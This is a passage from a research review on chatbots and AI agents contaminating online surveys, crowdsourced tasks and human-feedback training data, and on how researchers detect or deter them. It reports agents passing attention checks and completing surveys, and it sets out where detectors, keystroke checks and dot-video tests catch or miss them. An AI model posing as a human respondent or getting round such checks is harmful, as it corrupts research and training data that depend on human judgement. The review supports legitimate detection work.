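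Rothschild and colleagues also say that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can validate his central claims. This criticism is only partly fair, because his manuscript links to the code for generating and analysing the agent's answers, and he says he withheld only the scripts that submit them to a survey. Other researchers can therefore check how the agent answers questions, but cannot readily test how well it would do in a panel.

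### Results after removing suspicious answers

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk, where 41% of respondents had failed a test meant to detect AI agents, and 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding everyone who had failed lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from the in-person average.

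The researchers infer that AI responses had inflated the rating, and they may be right. But people who use AI on surveys presumably find it more acceptable than other people do, so some of the excluded ratings could be sincere. Removing those would make the sample look more disapproving than it was.

A study of four software engineering surveys covers more questions. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), the researchers went back to surveys they had run themselves, mainly through Prolific. Two of them read the answers and looked for signs such as repeated story structures, stock phrases and implausible details. They removed 98 of 487 respondents and compared the results:

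| Survey | Respondents | Removed | Largest change reported in a fixed-choice answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology education in the Global South | 81 | 19 | First in family at university: 40.7% to 35.5% |
| Student cheating with AI | 145 | 29 | Black participants: 29.7% to 23.3% |
| Safe spaces in software education | 133 | 41 | Aware of safe spaces: 67.7% to 62.0% |
| LLM use by developers | 128 | 9 | Think about LLMs "often": 42.2% to 38.7% |

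These changes are small given how many people the researchers removed. In the safe-spaces survey, removing 31% of the sample moved the result by less than six points. The percentages imply that about 80% of the suspicious respondents said they were aware of safe spaces, compared with 62% of the rest. Multiplying that 18-point gap by 0.31 gives the shift.

The open-ended answers changed more. In the same survey, the number of answers about learning through mistakes and questions fell from 20 to 6, whereas removing 31% at random would have left about 14. In the cheating survey, descriptions of using AI to generate code fell from 23 to 11. Some of the most vivid answers were also removed, including an account of "camping out overnight" in a library during a power cut. The broad themes remained, but quoting the removed answers in a report would have given a more dramatic picture of students'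 lives.

This contrast comes partly from the method. De Souza Santos and colleagues identified suspicious respondents by reading their open-ended answers for repetition, so removing those respondents was bound to make the most repeated ideas less common. They had no independent way to tell who had used AI. A commercial detector gave 10 of the 41 suspicious answers in the safe-spaces survey a 0% probability of being AI-generated.

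Removing respondents may also have biased the results. In the cheating survey, about 16 of the 29 people removed (55%) had described themselves as Black, compared with 23% of those who remained. Some of those removed may have invented a background to qualify. Others may have been real students who used an LLM to polish their English, and removing them would distort any finding about Black students.

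### Human-feedback data

AI developers pay people to compare, rate and write answers for use in training. In one common method, a worker reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second AI system that gives higher scores to the kinds of answer people chose. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. If a worker submits a chatbot's choice instead of their own, that choice helps train the reward model and, through it, the main model.

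Suppose that people are evenly split between a blunt answer and a cautious one, while an LLM picks the cautious one 80% of the time. If 10% of the labels come from the LLM, the measured preference for the cautious answer is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53%

Training can enlarge this three-point error. Reward models commonly turn a preference into a difference in score by taking the logarithm of the odds, which here is ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. The developer then trains the main model to get high scores, with a penalty, β, for moving away from its original behaviour. For a model that initially gave the two answers equally often, the ideal result of this training is

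odds of the cautious answer = e^(score difference / β)

With β at 0.1, the odds are 3.3 to 1, so the model gives the cautious answer 77% of the time. The exact figure means little, because it depends on β and on how the developer scales the scores, and because real answers differ in many ways at once. A genuine 53% majority would have the same effect. Still, a slight preference that no group of people held could become a strong tendency in the trained model in this way.

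Contamination does the most damage where people disagree. With the same contamination, a human majority of up to 53% for the blunt answer would turn into a majority for the cautious one, while a 90% majority would only shrink to 83%. Factual questions with obvious answers are therefore fairly safe, but contested questions of tone, politics or values are more exposed.

Treating agreement between workers as a sign of quality could make the problem worse by favouring those who submit an LLM's choice. Two people choosing independently between two evenly matched answers agree half the time. If the LLM picks one of the answers 80% of the time, two workers who each submit its choice agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

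Contamination also affects the example answers that workers write for models to imitate. The keyword result suggests that LLM-written examples might be better than human ones on a narrow task, but they would also be more alike. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns of losing the unusual answers and preferences that help train capable models.

Developers also use AI feedback openly, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI method, where a model compares answers against a written set of principles. The developer knows which labels came from the model and can check them against human ones. It can also correct for them if it knows the share of LLM labels and how often the LLM prefers a given answer. If 10% of labels come from an LLM that prefers the answer 80% of the time, and the overall preference is 53%, the human preference is (53% − 8%) / 0.9 = 50%. When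 workers secretly use a chatbot, the developer knows neither the share nor the LLM's preference. It has also paid for human judgement, perhaps to check an AI system, and received the judgement of another AI system.

How often paid raters do this is uncertain. The nearest estimate is the 1% of Prolific submissions, but Sehgal and colleagues did not report a separate rate for feedback tasks. Workers used AI for choices and ratings as well as writing, and were more likely to use it in studies that took longer and paid more. If feedback tasks are longer and better paid than the average survey, their rate could well be above 1%.

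## Tests of detection and prevention

Researchers can try to stop people from using LLMs, or they can look for affected responses afterwards. Doing both well is hard because some obstacles to LLM use also remove the traces it leaves.

### Requests and hurdles

In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues report giving the same summarising task to 720 workers on 23 July 2023, about three weeks after their first Prolific study. They combined three versions of the instructions with three versions of the page and randomly assigned about 80 workers to each combination. One version of the instructions did not mention AI. Another made an indirect request for the "best human generated responses possible", in the worker's own words. The third directly told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and warned that the researchers would be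 monitoring them. The page showed the abstract as ordinary text, as an image, or as text with copying and pasting disabled.

The researchers estimated LLM use by averaging their classifier's adjusted probabilities:

| | Ordinary page | Text as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

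Each figure is uncertain by plus or minus four to seven percentage points, so the averages across rows and columns are more reliable. On average, the direct request lowered use by about 6 points and each hurdle lowered it by 7 or 8. The indirect request lowered it by 2 points, which could be due to chance. Combining a direct request with a hurdle cut use by a little over 40%.

The true reduction may have been larger, because the classifier mistakes some human summaries for synthetic ones whatever workers are asked to do. If it wrongly flags 9% of human summaries, the share it flagged in the earlier study among workers who had not pasted anything, then actual use fell from about 20% to about 8%. The reduction could also have been smaller, because workers who have to retype a chatbot's text may alter it enough for the classifier to miss it.

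Hurdles probably worked because they took away the time saved by using an LLM. Workers who admitted using one finished 22% faster than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant among workers who faced a hurdle.

After the task, the researchers asked everyone whether they had used AI and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. On the ordinary page, the direct request reduced the share who said yes from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of LLM use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request may have discouraged honesty more than LLM use, although the drop in admissions amounts to only about ten people. The researchers also looked for two signs of LLM use that seldom appear in honest work: stray blank lines from ChatGPT's web page, and summaries finished faster than anyone could read the abstract and type. Of the 31 workers with either sign, only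 11 admitted using an LLM.

Disabling copying and pasting made those signs much rarer. With pasting disabled and a direct request not to use LLMs, the signs identified nobody, but the classifier still estimated LLM use at 15.8%.

The direct request also reduced the share of essential keywords in the summaries by 5.8%. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports a similar loss among the summaries that the classifier labelled as human, so the drop in LLM-written summaries can't fully explain it. The researchers suspect that the request made workers wary of reusing phrases from the abstract. If so, it changed the behaviour that researchers studying human summarising would want to measure.

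### The same measures on an opinion survey

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried similar measures on a more typical survey, with open-ended and multiple-choice questions about drones and privacy. They recruited 250 people in July and August 2025. They suspected participants of using an LLM if they admitted it, if they copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or if they pasted as many times as there were open-ended questions.

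| Platform | Version of the survey | Participants | Suspected LLM use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten minutes, for twice the pay | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk | Five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk | Five minutes, with pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The platform mattered far more than the other factors. Neither the longer survey nor the request made a statistically significant difference, and Xu and Malkin call the result for the request inconclusive. Even if the request had stopped all LLM use, a fall from four people in 50 (8%) to none would not have been significant in groups of this size. The study therefore doesn't contradict the 2023 experiment, which started from a much higher rate of LLM use and had more participants.

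The requests also differed. Veselovsky and colleagues warned workers about monitoring, whereas Xu and Malkin explained why they needed real opinions and asked people to agree to answer without AI. Giving an opinion about drones is less work than summarising a medical abstract, so fewer people may have been tempted to use AI.

On MTurk, disabling copying and pasting seems to have reduced LLM use by about two-thirds. The comparison is rough because Xu and Malkin could no longer count pastes and had to judge each response from other evidence. They also found that 29.4% of the responses contained useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. They advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it. That advice may not apply elsewhere, since neither hurdle significantly affected the content of summaries in the Prolific experiment.

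Xu and Malkin found no sign that any participant had used a browser agent, so in February 2026 they ran three commercial agents on the survey, 90 times each. Gemini's agent declined every time. On the ordinary version, Claude's agent completed 17 of 30 runs and Perplexity's completed 21. When the survey asked respondents not to use AI, the figures fell to 0 and 7. The survey also asked whether respondents had used AI, and the agents answered yes in 61 of their 63 completed surveys, a far higher rate of disclosure than among the workers in 2023. Asking respondents not to use AI and asking whether they did are therefore simple ways to deter or detect commercial agents with ordinary settings. However, these agents change often, and agents built to take surveys may behave differently.

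### Detectors that read the answers

The classifier in the 2023 studies had to recognise summaries of 16 known abstracts, whereas a detector for surveys has to work on short answers to questions it has never seen. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) built the ASURRE benchmark to test this in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*. Its human answers come from three surveys that predate widespread LLM use: one of PhD students, one of researchers about social media, and one of technology workers about mental health. The team had LLMs polish those answers, write new ones from the question alone, or imitate a particular respondent through the whole survey.

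Researchers scored six existing detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When an LLM had written answers from the question alone, the best detector on each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93. For polished answers, the best scores were 0.64 to 0.74. For agents imitating a whole respondent, the best detector in each setting averaged 0.61.

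Wang and colleagues then tried using how each respondent had filled in the survey instead of the wording of the answers. Their method measures the length of the shortest answer, how much answer lengths vary, how closely the answers match the questions in meaning, and how many questions the respondent answered. People leave many questions blank and often write only a word or two. On the mental health survey, agents typically answered ten open-ended questions, compared with two for people. The method compares each measurement with those of five respondents known to be human, and bases a response's score on the measurement that differs most from theirs in the direction typical of LLMs.

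The new method raised the average AUROC by 0.14, to 0.75. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of people, it catches 27.7% of the agents' responses, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. If such agents produced 1% of 10,000 responses, the method would correctly flag 28 responses and wrongly flag 495. Wang and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose responses for human review, and not as grounds for excluding people or refusing to pay them.

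Developers sometimes advertise a more flattering measure, precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are AI-written. NORC, an American survey organisation, says its detector for open-ended answers has a precision above 99%. But precision falls when AI-written answers are rarer. A detector that catches 90% of AI-written answers and has 99% precision on a test where half the answers are AI-written would have only about 50% precision on a survey where 1% are.

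### Keystrokes and moving pictures

Recording how participants enter text avoids the need to judge its style. The tool in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* flags anyone who pastes text or presses too few keys for the length of their answer. Asher and colleagues then compared the recorded keystrokes with each flagged answer by hand, to see whether the person could have typed it. They arrived at their figure of 9% this way, in studies that already had measures to deter AI use. The flagged participants also answered questionnaires less consistently and were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant.

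The manual check matters because copying and pasting are common. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30.7% of the participants who could copy or paste did so at least once. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Many of the answers looked LLM-written, with phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But the 45% includes everyone who tried to copy or paste, so the share who used an LLM this way was probably lower.

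Xu and Malkin also asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected LLM users, 16 named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. As a test, naming a scientist would have a sensitivity of 35% and a false-positive rate under 1%. These figures are uncertain because 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk and most of the other participants were on Prolific, so some of the difference may be between the two platforms' workers.

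Ordinary attention checks are of little use against agents, since Westwood's agent passed 99.8% of them. Bleeker and Gotsch (2025) propose a visual check in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*. A short video shows a number made of random black and white dots on a background of the same dots. The number is invisible in any single frame, but people see it at once in the video because it moves differently from the background. Of 182 Prolific participants, 181 entered the right number, in 10.7 seconds on average. All 27 students who took the test in a supervised session also passed.

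The false-positive rate is therefore probably below about 3%, at least for people with normal vision. Sensitivity is less certain. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every trial, but newer models have overtaken both of these 2025 models, so the test needs repeating. It also detects only software that takes the survey by itself. Someone who watches the video and then asks ChatGPT for the answers will pass, though the typing test, one of five that Zhang and colleagues validated, might catch them. Bleeker and Gotsch advise warning participants first, because nobody has established whether the flickering could trigger seizures.

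### Pew's test of three screening methods

Pollsters were removing bad respondents long before chatbots existed. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tests their methods on a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults conducted in November 2024. The test covers bogus respondents of every kind, meaning those who make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward. Only about 1% of the answers to an open-ended question looked AI-written, though subtler ones may have escaped notice.

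Pew compared three methods of screening respondents. The first used trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station (10% said they had). The second was Sentry, a commercial system from CloudResearch that asks people a few questions and checks their devices before a survey starts. The third asked for a name and address and kept only people Pew could find in a national voter file.

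| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Irrelevant, gibberish or AI-like open-ended answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average advantage of being listed first, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

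Trap questions and Sentry clearly improved the data but did not fix it. Sentry removed nearly half the sample, yet its results were much like those of four trap questions. Matching respondents to the voter file made two of the measures worse, because about half the sample declined to give their details and those people were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details.

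All three methods moved the estimate in the last row further from the actual result, which was a Trump win by about two points. Most of the bogus respondents had claimed to have voted for Trump, probably because he won, since similar respondents in an earlier Pew study favoured Biden when asked about 2020. The bogus Trump votes had offset a surplus of Harris voters among the genuine respondents. Removing AI responses could expose other errors in a sample in the same way.

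These results provide little evidence about how well the methods would catch AI agents. The trap questions mainly catch people who say yes to everything, and a capable language model would presumably answer no when asked whether it had been to the space station.

### Changes to studies and platforms

Researchers have proposed many other measures but tested few of them. Rilla and colleagues list ten kinds, with drawbacks for each. Spoken or webcam answers are harder to automate, for instance, but recordings intrude on privacy. Reminders not to use AI can make participants suspect that others are using it, and this suspicion can change how they behave. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026), in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, add that restrictions on pasting can hinder people who use assistive technology, and that extra checks may bias a sample by excluding some people.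 They would prefer software to analyse mouse movements and typing on the spot, without storing the records for long. They also want journals to require authors to report how they looked for bots, which would demand nothing extra of participants.

Tracking workers across studies looks like the most promising of the untested ideas. Sehgal and colleagues found that about 5% of workers produced most of the AI-assisted submissions. A researcher sees each of those workers once, but the platform has hundreds of their submissions and can combine evidence that is weak in any single study. The detector that catches 27.7% of agent responses also wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If a platform ran it on 20 studies per worker and investigated anyone with at least four flags, it would catch about 85% of workers who always used such an agent and wrongly investigate 1.6% of those who never did. These figures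 assume that errors in different studies are independent, but the detector may repeatedly flag someone who answers in an unusual way, so a person would still need to review each case. Platforms would also have to keep detailed records of how people work.

Refusing to pay for banned AI use is harder to justify on current evidence. When AI use is rare, most of the people a detector flags are innocent, and they would lose wages for work they had done. A penalty might deter some people, since researchers approve almost all AI-assisted work and a worker who ignores a ban seldom loses anything. But neither prevention study tested one, and both paid everyone. Xu and Malkin want platforms to make it easier to report suspected users and to keep reputation records so that reports have consequences. That seems fairer, because workers could then be penalized only after repeated evidence. Rilla and colleagues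 suggest that platforms refund researchers for contaminated data, which would also give the platforms a reason to prevent it.

The evidence is better for panels recruited by random sampling. The organisers select people from a list that covers the whole population, so nobody can volunteer or open multiple accounts. In a 2023 Pew study, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon things, compared with 1% to 2% of respondents from random-sample panels. Mercer considers such panels generally immune to bogus respondents, though Pew runs one itself. Random recruitment protects against fake and duplicate accounts, but a genuine panel member can still ask a chatbot for help.

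Supervised sessions deal with that problem more directly. Rilla and colleagues suggest having participants answer aloud on a video call while a researcher records them, or bringing them into a laboratory where the researcher controls the computer. They consider live sessions the strongest form of verification, but this is a judgement, not a test result. The sessions take far more staff time than an online survey, and laboratory sessions exclude people who can't travel there.

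Some projects don't need any of these precautions. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* suggests asking whether the data must represent human behaviour, preferences or opinions, and if so, whether their diversity matters. A company that only wants good summaries of medical abstracts doesn't need the data to represent any of these. The synthetic summaries kept more of the essential keywords, so banning language models might well make the product worse, and it would be hardest on workers who need help with their English. But a chatbot can write the summary for much less than $15 an hour, so paying a worker that much makes sense mainly if they check the summary against the abstract, and the company should ask for this in the instructions.
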